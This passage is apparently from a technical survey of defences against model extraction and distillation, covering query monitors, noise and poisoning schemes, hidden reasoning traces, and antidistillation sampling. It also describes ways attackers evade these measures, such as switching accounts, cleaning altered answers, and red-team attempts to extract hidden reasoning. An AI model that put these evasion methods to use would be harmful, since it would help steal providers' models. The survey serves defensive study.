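Both methods can combine several accounts. In one test, with 1,000 queries from each account, the coverage estimate was 28% for a single account, 51% for three together and 69% for five. Finding the right accounts to combine is harder. Kesarwani and colleagues tested ten users, but a network of 5,000 accounts has about 12.5 million pairs to check. Their faster method starts with the account that has learned most and repeatedly adds whichever one increases the total most. A high combined estimate doesn't prove collusion. Zheng and colleagues object that counting everybody's queries together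 produces many false alarms, since unrelated customers can also cover most of a model between them.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, replaced the information-gain measure because training a tree is slow and a tree represents complex models poorly. Their Monitor compares queries directly with the training data. It joins each query to its answer, forming a record *u*, and calculates

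*I*ᵤ = PCC(*D*, *u*) × *I*_D − PCC(*Q*, *u*) × *I*_Q

*D* is the training data, and *Q* is the client's earlier queries with their answers. PCC is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. *I*_D and *I*_Q are the entropies of *D* and *Q*, which measure how much information each set contains. The first term estimates how much of the training data's information the new record contains, and the second subtracts the information the client already had.

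Monitor adds up these amounts for each class and divides each sum by the total information in that class. It then averages the results, weighting each class by how common it is, much as Kesarwani and colleagues' coverage method does. If 40% of a spam filter's training data is spam, and a client has extracted 30% of the information about spam and 50% of the information about other mail, the status is 42%.

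Yan and colleagues compared both estimates with how closely a clone actually agreed with a logistic regression spam filter. The attacker repeated each query.

| Times each query was sent | Clone's true agreement | Monitor's estimate | Information-gain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 69.90% | 60.74% | 29.47% |
| 36 | 89.94% | 82.38% | 60.04% |

If the alarm were set at 60%, Monitor would trigger it after about 800 queries and the older estimate would trigger it after about 1,700. Both estimates were too low, but Monitor's error was much smaller.

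Queries that resemble the training data raise the monitor's score, whereas other detectors look for unusual inputs. This makes the monitor relevant to attackers with realistic data, whom those detectors tend to miss. But honest customers also send realistic data, and one who sends many queries may score as high as an attacker. An attacker who sends unrelated photographs might score low while still learning a good deal about the model.

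### How the estimate sets the noise

Yan and colleagues' defence, monitoring-based differential privacy, turns the leakage estimate into a privacy budget for the next answer. The owner sets a total budget, ε, and a maximum tolerable leakage, *L*ₜ. If the client's earlier queries have leaked *L*ᵢ, the budget for query *i* is

εᵢ = √(*p*(*L*ₜ − *L*ᵢ)), where *p* = 9ε² / (4*L*ₜ³)

The scaling factor *p* makes the area under the curve from zero to maximum leakage equal the total budget. The curve falls slowly at first and then steeply. In Yan and colleagues' illustration, *L*ₜ is 10 and ε is 6.67, so *p* is 0.1. The table applies those budgets to the boundary layer and gives the number of independent answers a client would need for the majority answer to be right 99% of the time.

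| Leakage so far | Budget for the next answer | Labels kept in the zone | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 84% | 9 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 79% | 13 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 70% | about 30 |
| 9.9 | 0.10 | 61% | about 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 50% | no number is enough |

For each query, the system gets the model's true answer, looks up the client's accumulated leakage, calculates the query's privacy budget and adds the corresponding noise. It then uses the noisy answer to update the leakage and subtracts the query's budget from the total. Any defence that takes a privacy budget can supply the noise. With the boundary layer, queries outside its zone still get exact labels.

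The subtraction matters because the published algorithm recalculates *p* from the remaining budget before each answer. In the illustration, the budget of a client that had learned nothing would drop from 1 to about 0.23 by the tenth query, and the share of labels kept in the zone would fall from 84% to 67%. The noise therefore depends on how many queries a client has sent as well as what it has learned, which penalises heavy users.

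Yan and colleagues tested logistic regression and small neural networks on four datasets, ranging from 401 records with 5 inputs each to 8,124 mushroom records with 112. The repeated-query attack produced clones with over 80% agreement on every dataset when the defense was the boundary layer with a fixed budget or rounding probabilities to two decimal places. When the monitor controlled the noise, heavy attacks produced clones that were between 50% and 60% accurate; guessing between two classes gives 50%. After 20,000 queries, the service's accuracy ranged from about 84% with the smallest budgets to 96% with the largest.

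The comparison probably overstates the new defence's advantage. Both systems had an ε of 1, but the fixed version applies it to each answer, while the monitored version divides it among all of them. Over 20,000 answers, the average ε per answer would be at most 0.00005, at which the layer keeps only 50.25% of labels in the zone. If the tests followed the published algorithm, the monitored version added far more noise for most of the attack. A fair test would give both versions the same average noise, to check whether increasing it over time still helped, and would include the boundary layer's cache.

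Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method slows extraction but does not stop it, and that it works less well on models with many inputs. They leave it to the service's design to deal with attackers who work together. Each new account starts with no recorded leakage and a full budget, so attackers could stay at the top of the table by switching to new accounts, unless the provider linked them. A client may also notice the increasing noise and infer that its score has risen.

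### What customers near the boundary lose

The boundary layer concentrates its errors on the cases where the classifier is least certain. With the mushroom model at ε = 0.01, a customer asking about a poisonous mushroom near the decision boundary would have about a 46% chance of being told it was edible. Because the layer stores its answer, asking again would return the same one.

Such cases need not be rare. If the layer changes 46% of labels in the zone and 10% of labels overall, about 22% of queries must be in the zone. If it changes 20% overall, the share is 43%. The share also varies among image classifiers. In *ADS-C*, the top class was less than 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up for 2.4% of images in a dataset with ten kinds of objects, and for 13.4% in a dataset with 100 kinds.

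Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, worked out what the provider gets in return. In their analysis, the provider chooses each label by a fair coin flip in a zone that contains 20% of queries. Half of those labels are wrong, so the service is right 90% of the time. The attacker cannot tell the true model from one that gives the opposite label throughout the zone. If it picks between the two at random, its clone agrees with the original on either 100% or 80% of queries, an average of 90%, so the attacker loses as much accuracy as honest customers do.

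*ADS-C* calls such an even exchange no better than deploying a worse model. Zheng and colleagues' image results were probably even worse, since they gained at most 4 points while allowing up to a tenth of customers' answers to change. They argue that the last few points of clone quality are worth more than they seem. In one test, the attacker needed 15,000 queries to raise its agreement from 90% to 97%, and the defence cancelled that gain while changing 11% of answers. The argument is reasonable if the attacker needs a nearly perfect copy, but an attacker who would be satisfied with 90% loses little.

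Tying the noise to the monitor's score can improve the trade-off between protection and accuracy, because accounts with low scores keep most of their accuracy. How much it improves depends on whether honest customers get low scores. Yan and colleagues report the service's average accuracy, not the accuracy that its heaviest legitimate users receive.

### Recent versions

The closest recent successor, *ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025), changes what the monitor measures. It protects graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as the members of a social network. The provider divides the items in its training data into communities, groups whose members have more links to one another than to outsiders. It matches each query to the nearest community and alters the answers more strongly as an account's queries cover a larger share of the communities.

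A customer with a narrow purpose, such as advertising to one group of similar users, would see little noise under this defence. An extractor needs varied queries, and in Xu and colleagues' tests, clones trained on varied queries were better than clones trained on similar ones. The attacker in these tests has data of the same kind as the training data, so the defence doesn't depend on the attacker's queries looking strange. Xu and colleagues report that, across six datasets and four model designs, the noise made extraction impossible while the service remained accurate for ordinary tasks.

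However, an honest customer who needs to examine the whole network would look like an extractor. The method also measures coverage separately for each account, so splitting queries among accounts would again reduce the noise.

*ADS-C* instead alters the probabilities for every client, in a direction meant to harm a clone. It limits the change for each input so that the top class always stays the same, which leaves customers who use only the top label unaffected. The alteration depends on the input and not on a random draw, so repeating a query reveals nothing new. Clones trained on the altered probabilities lost 29.6 points of accuracy with ten kinds of objects and 17.4 with 100 kinds. The top labels remain as useful to an extractor as before. The boundary layer tried to close this gap by making some of them wrong.

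## Degrading the answers of language models

A service that classifies road signs can mislead a flagged client by returning the wrong label. A language model's answer has no single correct version, since there may be dozens of good ways to fix a program or explain a contract. A provider that wants to make the text less useful for training therefore has to choose whether to alter the facts, break the code, weaken the explanation or reduce the detail. Broken code is easy to spot because it fails when the client runs it, but a flawed explanation can go unnoticed for longer, by honest customers as well as distillers.

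Text also gives a student model more to learn from than a label does. If the answer to a maths problem comes with a reasoning trace, the student can imitate the steps instead of having to find the method from only the number 408. *Issue Brief Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes traces as a prime target for distillers because they reflect how a model reaches its answer. OpenAI says a trace can also reveal information that the final answer leaves out.

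Providers have four main ways to make text less useful for distillation, and only some of them need a flag.

| Option | Who is affected | What the client may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold or summarise the reasoning | Everyone | A summary in place of the full trace |
| Drop stored reasoning from a request | Anyone whose request breaks a fixed rule | An error, or a slower and more expensive answer |
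| Route the request to a weaker model | Clients whose requests the monitor flags | An answer from a different model |
| Word answers so that they teach less | Everyone, in the published designs, though a provider could limit it to flagged clients | Odd wording and more mistakes |

### Withholding or summarising the reasoning

OpenAI shows customers a summary of its models' reasoning and hides the full trace. 日本時事新聞 describes an experiment OpenAI published in November 2026 on how much this affects distillation. A teacher model from OpenAI's Astra class worked through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two student models from the same starting model, one on the full traces and one on the summaries that customers see. Afterwards it gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to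 correct answers.

OpenAI tested the students on two cybersecurity tests, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as the programs that browsers use. OpenAI also varied the reasoning budget, the amount of text a student could write before answering.

| Test | Stage | Reasoning budget, in weighted tokens | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
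|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | about 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | about 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | about 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | about 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full traces did better on both tests with the largest budget, but worse on ExploitBench with a small one. Perhaps training on full traces had made it reason at length, so having to stop early hurt its performance more. OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces limits how much capability a distiller can transfer, and it plans to test other students and training methods.

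A distiller can sometimes make up much of the difference with reinforcement learning. On SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on summaries had only 11% of the other student's score before reinforcement learning, but 80% afterwards. On ExploitBench, its score rose only from 68% to 73% of the other student's, and the gap between them grew from 6.4 to 9.8 points.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about summaries in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They tested students of at most 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, students trained on material based on a teacher's summaries and final answers improved about as much as students trained on its full traces. Javaheri and colleagues also copied reasoning ability from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash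 3.6, using only what ordinary customers can see. They reported the results to the three companies before publication.

They think this is because distillation and reinforcement learning improve a student in different ways. Distillation mainly increases the number of problems that the student can solve at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning makes it solve them more reliably. A student that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen whatever worked. The student may therefore need only a rough guide to the method, which a summary can provide.

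The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Long security tasks may depend more than school mathematics does on details that a summary leaves out. OpenAI also used only light reinforcement learning, and a company that trains large models would use much more. OpenAI's experiment is still more relevant to providers of such models, because it used a current commercial model as the teacher and tested the abilities that those providers most want to protect.

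A summary protects nothing if the client can get the full trace. OpenAI used six attacking models to test how well the trace stays hidden, and their success rate fell from 54.0% to 0.2%. The attackers could adapt to the target's responses, so the test was harder than one with a fixed list of attacks. OpenAI has since begun adding some of the improved defences to the older GPT-6 Astra. But the test didn't measure what a student can learn from the text that remains visible. Even if the trace were perfectly hidden, a distiller in OpenAI's other experiment would still have the summaries, and its student would score 26.2% on ExploitBench instead of 36.0%.

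Honest customers lose the full trace too. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to see what an automated agent is doing. The first sign that an agent has gone wrong often appears in its reasoning, so hiding the reasoning can let a harmful process run longer. A provider could show full traces to everyone except flagged clients, but a distiller would collect them until the provider flagged it.

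Summarising the final answers as well would leave distillers less to train on. Javaheri and colleagues point out that providers can't easily do this, because a researcher who asks for a proof needs all its steps, just as a distiller does.

### Dropping stored reasoning

Anthropic's API returns a model's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer's software stores and sends back with the next message so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Distillers have tried to recover the hidden text from these blocks. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* sets out two rules that limit what a client can do with them.

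Under one rule, the API checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the API returns an error instead of an answer. A developer can instead have the API remove the affected blocks, answer without them and list the removed blocks in the response. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because the model may have to write much more text to make up for the lost reasoning.

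The other rule ties reasoning to an account. On Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a thinking block, or an account linked to it, can use the block. If a request contains reasoning from an unlinked account, the API drops that reasoning and answers anyway, without returning an error. The answer may take longer and use more tokens. The rule protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes bans more effective, since a distiller can't take its harvested transcripts to a new account and continue.

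Suppose a company runs a chatbot that shortens old conversations to save money. The visible error would stop the chatbot the first time it did this, and the developers could look up the cause. If the company instead moved the chatbot to an unlinked account in the middle of a conversation, it would get no error. Users might wait longer and the bill might rise, and the developers could easily blame the model. The silent drop keeps the service running but makes the problem harder to diagnose.

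Anthropic publishes both rules, and neither involves a false answer or a secret judgement about the customer, so even the silent drop is much less deceptive than silent degradation.

The rules apply whether or not an account has been flagged, although Anthropic first used account age as a rough substitute for a flag. It began by enforcing the rule about changed conversations only on new accounts, where distillation abuse was most concentrated. Older accounts remain exempt on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but the rule covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Honest new customers therefore had to adapt sooner than established ones.

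If a client changes an earlier message in a conversation with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's API instead automatically drops the reasoning that came after it. 日本時事新聞 lists ordinary reasons for such changes, including replacing old messages with a summary, cutting the output of an outside tool and changing the settings partway through. The model then has to redo the dropped reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without rewriting it. It also offers a tool that shortens conversations while preserving the reasoning that follows.

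### Routing to a weaker model

A provider can pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. According to *claude opus 4 8*, an entry in the online wiki jc-aiwiki, as of June 2026 Claude Fable 5 sent distillation queries to Opus 4.8, along with queries about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A wiki is weak evidence of how Anthropic's system worked, but the description fits the visible switch to Opus 4.8 that Anthropic introduced that month for requests about developing frontier models.

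Routing is gentler than refusal because a customer whom the monitor flags by mistake still gets a competent answer, and can go elsewhere if it isn't good enough. However, 许 reports that Anthropic's older models can't read the reasoning of its newer ones, so a customer whose request moves to an older model in the middle of a long task may lose the reasoning so far as well as the stronger model.

A distiller can learn only what the weaker model can do, so the protection depends on the gap in capability between the two models. Opus 4.8 would be a strong substitute. According to the wiki, it scores 88.6% on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, and the student that Anthropic trained on its full traces came within about eight points of that. A distiller sent to Opus 4.8 would miss whatever is new in Fable 5, but it would still be copying a better model than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the older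 models that Alibaba's campaign targeted.

A provider could choose a much weaker fallback model, but then a mistaken flag would do more harm. It could also answer flagged requests without showing the weaker model's reasoning, which would affect honest customers less than a poor answer would.

### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can also leave the reasoning visible but change how the model writes it. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) aimed to produce reasoning traces that still lead the teacher model to the right answer but make a student model worse if it trains on them. The idea resembles prediction poisoning for image classifiers.

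A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Antidistillation sampling changes the probabilities to favour tokens that would harm a student model trained on the output. The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will use, so it measures the harm on its own proxy model and on a task it chooses, such as a set of maths problems.

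Let θ be the proxy's parameters and ℓ(θ) its loss on the task, which rises as the proxy gets worse. Let *p*(*x*; θ) be the probability that the proxy gives to token *x* after the text so far. If the proxy takes one training step of size η to make *x* more likely, its loss changes by

Δ(*x*) = ℓ(θ + η∇log *p*(*x*; θ)) − ℓ(θ)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to increase a quantity fastest. A positive Δ means that learning to write *x* makes the proxy worse at the task. The teacher then draws its next token with a probability proportional to

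exp(log *p*_T(*x*) / τ + λΔ(*x*))

Here *p*_T(*x*) is the teacher's own probability for the token. The temperature, τ, sets how random the choice is, and λ sets the weight given to harming the student. When λ is zero, the teacher generates text normally.

For example, suppose τ is 1 and the teacher's next word is "so" with a probability of 60%, "then" with 30% or "but" with 10%. If the three words have Δ values of −1, 1 and 2, a λ of 0.1 changes the probabilities only slightly, to about 54%, 33% and 12%. A λ of 0.5 changes them to 32%, 44% and 24%, making "then" the most likely word. All three words might suit the sentence equally well, but over a long trace some of these substitutions will cause the teacher to make a mistake.

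Calculating Δ directly would be far too slow, since the provider would have to test the proxy on the whole task for every possible next token. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They calculate the gradient *g* = ∇ℓ(θ) once, which gives the direction in which the proxy gets worse fastest, and save a second copy of the proxy with its parameters moved slightly that way. Apart from a constant factor, this formula then approximates Δ:

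(log *p*(*x*; θ + ε*g*) − log *p*(*x*; θ)) / ε

ε is very small, 0.0001 in the tests. A token scores highly if the slightly worse copy is more likely to produce it than the original proxy is. The provider has to run both models at each step, but one run of each scores every possible token.

### What it cost the teacher

Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters, and a proxy and a student with 3 billion each. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student was a Llama model, so the provider didn't have to guess the distiller's design correctly. They tested on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH, a harder set.

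*Antidistillation Sampling* compares the method with raising the temperature, which spoils the traces by making the teacher's writing more random. Raising the temperature left the student worse than before distillation only once the teacher's own accuracy had fallen to 20%. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student while the teacher was still 70% accurate. In a talk with the same title, one of the method's inventors reported that at a milder setting, with the teacher 80% accurate, the student's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%.

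The method clearly beats random noise, but it also makes the teacher less accurate. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, the student's accuracy drops by about 40% for a 20% drop in the teacher's. Few companies could sell a model with that loss to customers who have a choice of suppliers, and Javaheri and colleagues consider even a 10% loss too much for a real service. The traces can also look strange. The talk mentions reasoning about a problem involving schoolchildren's money that looked mostly normal but contained pieces of computer code.

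Javaheri and colleagues then tested whether the damage to the student lasts. They trained half-billion-parameter students on traces from a teacher at three strengths of the defence, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Each student was worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered traces. They also did better than a student that had reinforcement learning but no distillation, so training on the altered traces still helped. Only the harshest setting did lasting damage, which the researchers attribute to the teacher's very poor performance.

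The experiment used a very small student model, and larger ones might behave differently. Reinforcement learning of this kind also needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, so a distiller trying to copy a model's legal advice or prose may find it harder to recover from degraded text.

### Later designs

*The Distillation Game*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, treats distillation as a game between a provider that must keep its answers useful and a distiller that adapts by giving more weight to the examples that teach its student most. Students trained this way did much better than passive students, which gave every example the same weight, so testing a defence only against passive students makes it look better than it is.

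The paper's own defence, Product-of-Experts, combines the teacher's probabilities with those of a proxy student as the teacher generates text, to suppress the outputs that would be most useful for distillation. A product of experts usually multiplies two models' probabilities, so a word is likely only if both models give it a high probability. A student learns little from words it already predicts, which is presumably why the combined output teaches it less. The teacher may also lose some of its more original steps, since a weaker model wouldn't predict them. The method requires only ordinary runs of the two models, without gradients, so adding it to a service takes little compute.

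Another approach changes the teacher once instead of adjusting each word as it writes, so the service doesn't need a proxy for each answer. The provider retrains only the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into probabilities for the next token. This training penalises text that a student would learn from easily. A provider could keep the normal layer for most customers and use the altered one for flagged clients. With antidistillation sampling, a provider could similarly target suspected clients by setting λ to zero for everyone else.

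### The advice to alter answers

The joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026 recommends this kind of targeting. It asks US AI companies to immediately improve detection, subtly alter their responses to suspected malicious distillation, and share information with other companies. The alterations are meant to reduce what distillers gain from their campaigns. The advisory's summary doesn't specify them, so a company could comply by leaving out detail, using something like antidistillation sampling or inserting errors.

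Most of the evidence in the advisory is about the threat. It names six Chinese companies, lists models they copied, and describes the extraction of billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The summary gives the recommendation's intended effect, but no experiment in which altered responses made a clone worse and no estimate of how many honest customers would receive the altered responses. The distillers' quality checks are also a reason to doubt that subtle changes would work for long.

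Research on antidistillation sampling offers only limited support. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiment, the mildest setting came closest to a subtle change, but reinforcement learning removed almost all of its effect. The setting that did lasting damage was so strong that anyone reading the traces would have noticed. These tests don't cover other alterations the agencies may have in mind, such as leaving out the one step that makes a long programming task work.

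Targeting solves the problem of the teacher's lost accuracy, at least on average. 许 reports that Anthropic's distillation classifier has a false positive rate below 0.1%. If a provider altered only the answers that such a classifier flagged, and this reduced their accuracy by a fifth, the average accuracy of honest customers' answers would fall by at most 0.02%. But a developer whose ordinary work resembles distillation could get worse answers every day, with mistakes subtle enough to look like the model's own.

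## Testing degraded answers against an attacker who cleans the data

Altered answers protect a model only if they still make the clone worse after the attacker has tried to clean them. The attacker can discard answers that look wrong, keep only the top label, or estimate the original answers. A defence may therefore fail even if it looks strong against an attacker who trains on the answers without cleaning them.

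*The Distillation Game* measured this difference for language models. Its adaptive students gave more weight to the most useful answers and were about 50% more accurate than passive ones against the best existing defences. They sent no extra queries, and a more elaborate attack could use the same weighting, so the paper treats the result as a lower bound on what leaks. Against adaptive students, the compute-heavy defences also lost much of their lead over Product-of-Experts, which needs less compute. Unlike OpenAI's test of hidden reasoning, *DistillGuard* (2026) tests only attackers who don't adapt, and it describes its results as upper bounds on protection.

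### The test procedure

A fair test has five steps:

1. Fix the number of queries, the data the attacker starts with and the model it will train.
2. Send the queries to the defended service and collect the altered answers.
3. Let the attacker filter, correct or reweight the answers, using whatever it could plausibly know about the defence.
4. Train the clone on the result.
5. Measure the clone's accuracy, its agreement with the original and the loss to honest clients.

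*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Few explicitly stated what the attacker knew and could do, and some tested different assumptions from the ones they stated. Only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with one another. Earlier work had also overlooked the advantage of starting from a pre-trained model. A clone that already recognises similar images has less to learn from the provider, so a test that trains every clone from scratch may make a defence look better than it is.

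Cleaning can also remove information that the clone needs along with the provider's hidden marks. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) has the attacker paraphrase a language model's answers, or translate them into French and back, before training. To check for this loss, it then measures the clone's ability and how closely the clone behaves like the original. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), a paraphrasing program called DIPPER failed to repair reasoning traces whose style the provider had altered. But DIPPER is built on T5, a language model from 2020, and a current model might do better.

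The loss to honest clients needs to be measured by both the service's accuracy and the ℓ₁ distance between the original and altered answers, which adds up the sizes of the changes in all the probabilities. If the road-sign service changes (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the top class stays the same but the distance is 0.40, out of a maximum of 2. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, found that a defence called reverse sigmoid did very well if they counted only lost accuracy, but it changed the probabilities so much that they doubted it was practical.

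### Which attackers to include

Each attacker in the table answers a different question about the defence.

| Attacker | What its clone tells the provider |
|---|---|
| Receives the original answers | How good a clone would be without the defence |
| Trains on the altered answers as received | How well the defence works against a careless attacker |
| Keeps only the top label | Whether the damage is confined to the other probabilities |
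| Discards suspect answers | Whether false answers do more than a refusal would |
| Estimates the original answers | Whether the attacker can reverse the distortion |
| Uses only its own data | How much the attacker gains from the service at all |

The cleaning method also has to suit the defence. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) compares antidistillation sampling with a defence that removes important steps from the reasoning. Its attacker collects four answers to each maths problem and uses a rule to select one for training. Using the same rule against both defences understated the threat to antidistillation sampling, because the defences damage the text in different ways. With the most effective rule for each defence, the student models scored 11.0% under antidistillation sampling and 11.9% under step removal.

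### Ways of choosing the false answer

Adding random noise is the simplest way to degrade answers and involves no optimisation. Mazeika and colleagues tested a version that moves some probability to a randomly chosen wrong class. When this reduced the service's own accuracy by one percentage point, the clone's accuracy fell only from 91.0% to 90.2%. Independent errors tend to cancel out during training. Wang and colleagues also found that altering each answer independently made little difference, in their case for a hate-speech detector where an attacker could get 90% of the original's performance for as little as $10. A constant shift towards the most common class among the attacker's queries misled the clone much more, because all the errors pointed the same way.

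The runner-up class that Juuti and colleagues suggested returning is more plausible than a random one, but it doesn't maximise the damage, because the clone can still learn from it which classes resemble each other. Adaptive misinformation uses a second model trained to give wrong answers.

**Prediction poisoning** chooses the answer that most disrupts the clone's training. Each training step moves the clone's parameters along the gradient that makes the given answer more likely. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, look for the altered answer *ỹ* that turns the step as far as possible from the one that the original answer *y* would cause:

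max over *ỹ*: ‖G<sup>T</sup>*ỹ* / ‖G<sup>T</sup>*ỹ*‖ − G<sup>T</sup>*y* / ‖G<sup>T</sup>*y*‖‖², subject to ‖*ỹ* − *y*‖₁ ≤ ε

Each row of the matrix G gives the direction that would make one class more likely, and ε is the largest distance the provider allows. The provider doesn't have the attacker's clone, so it calculates G on a stand-in model. It tries moving the answer towards each class and keeps the change that turns the step furthest.

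Suppose a clone has only two parameters, and the labels 50, 60 and 80 would move them by (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The original answer, (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), produces the step (1.4, 0.1). If ε is 0.5, the provider returns about (0.59, 0.11, 0.30), which turns the step by 18 degrees and keeps 50 as the top label. If ε is 1, it returns (0.38, 0.07, 0.55), which turns the step by 78 degrees but makes 80 the top label, so the car reads the sign as 80.

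On handwritten digits, prediction poisoning lowered the accuracy of a KnockoffNets clone from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the service's own accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On 200 kinds of bird, the clone's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the service's by two points. Random noise lowered the service's accuracy far more for similar protection.

**Gradient redirection**, by Mazeika and colleagues, steers every step towards the same target. Under prediction poisoning, the errors on two images can push the clone in opposite directions and cancel out. Redirection prevents this by fixing a target direction, *z*, and solving

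max over *ỹ*: ⟨G<sup>T</sup>*ỹ*, *z*⟩, subject to ‖*ỹ* − *y*‖₁ ≤ ε

The expression in brackets is how far the step moves the clone in the target direction. In the main version, *z* is a list of ones, so the altered answers push all the parameters upwards together. Each class's value is how far its label would move the clone towards the target. The provider adds up to ε/2 of probability to the class with the highest value and takes the same amount from the other classes, starting with the lowest. If the values for 50, 60 and 80 are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.7 and ε is 0.5, then (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) becomes (0.60, 0.40, 0). Mazeika and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best answer. Its main calculation takes about as long as three extra runs of the stand-in, while prediction poisoning needs a separate calculation for every class.

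**A noise transition matrix** applies one fixed rule to all answers. Wu, Fu and colleagues, in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, multiply the list of probabilities by a matrix, T, whose rows say how much of each class's probability goes to every other class. For three speed limits, it might be

| Original class | Share to 50 | Share to 60 | Share to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
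| 50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The confident answer (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) becomes about (0.38, 0.36, 0.27), and 50 is still the most likely reading. A less confident answer of (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) becomes (0.33, 0.37, 0.30), which changes the most likely reading to 60. The service therefore loses accuracy mainly on images with low-confidence answers.

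Wu and colleagues choose the matrix by simulating the attack. A stand-in clone takes a training step on the altered answers, and the provider then adjusts T to reduce

λL_align + (1 − λ)L_mis

L_align is small when the altered answer still favours the original label, and L_mis is small when the stand-in gives that label a low probability. λ sets the balance between them. The stand-in then trains on answers altered by the new matrix, and the cycle repeats. On the ten-object classifier, a clone reached 32.4% accuracy with the optimised matrix and 71.4% with a matrix that spread the same amount of noise evenly. The service was about one point less accurate with the optimised matrix.

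The table shows clone accuracy on ten kinds of objects when each defence lowers the service's accuracy by one percentage point. Related images show the same kinds of objects as the training data.

| Defence | Mazeika and colleagues, related images | Mazeika and colleagues, other images | Wu and colleagues, related images | Wu and colleagues, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 89.8% | 91.8% | 85.2% |
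| Random wrong class | 90.2% | 87.8% | 89.0% | 84.2% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 89.6% | 87.3% | 87.6% | 77.1% |
| Prediction poisoning | 87.4% | 84.9% | 88.7% | 80.6% |
| Gradient redirection | 83.6% | 82.5% | 87.3% | 77.4% |
| Noise transition matrix | – | – | 84.1% | 61.8% |

Some of the defences' rankings differ between studies. Adaptive misinformation did worse than prediction poisoning in Mazeika and colleagues' experiments but better in Wu and colleagues'. The two groups used different networks. With related images, even the transition matrix made a clone only about eight points worse than it was with no defence.

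All the clones in the table trained on the altered answers as received. The main experiments on the transition matrix include no attacker who tries to recover the original answers. Since the same matrix alters every answer, an attacker who worked it out could often reverse its effect, so the matrix may not keep its lead against such an attacker.

### ModelGuard

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, designed a defence on the assumption that the attacker will try to recover the original answers. Let *Y* be the original answers, *Ŷ* the altered ones and *Ỹ* the attacker's estimate of the originals. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the original answers that could have led to the altered ones. No estimate can do better than this limit:

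E‖*Ỹ* − *Y*‖² ≥ (NC / 2πe) exp(2h(*Y*|*Ŷ*) / NC)

N is the number of answers and C the number of classes. The conditional entropy h(*Y*|*Ŷ*) measures how uncertain the originals remain to someone who has seen the altered answers. It equals h(*Y*) − I(*Y*; *Ŷ*), where the mutual information I measures how much the altered answers reveal about the originals. ModelGuard therefore tries to minimise I(*Y*; *Ŷ*) while keeping each answer within a distance ε of the original and leaving the top label unchanged.

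The main version, ModelGuard-S, does this by giving many similar images the same answer. For each top label, the service keeps an ordered list of reference answers. It returns the earliest reference within ε of the original answer. If none is close enough, it returns the original and adds it to the end of the list.

Suppose ε is 0.5 and the first photograph of a 50 sign produces (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), which becomes the first reference. A second photograph produces (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), which becomes another reference because its distance from the first is 0.70. A third produces (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). This is closer to the second reference, but the service returns the first because it is also within 0.5 and comes earlier in the list.

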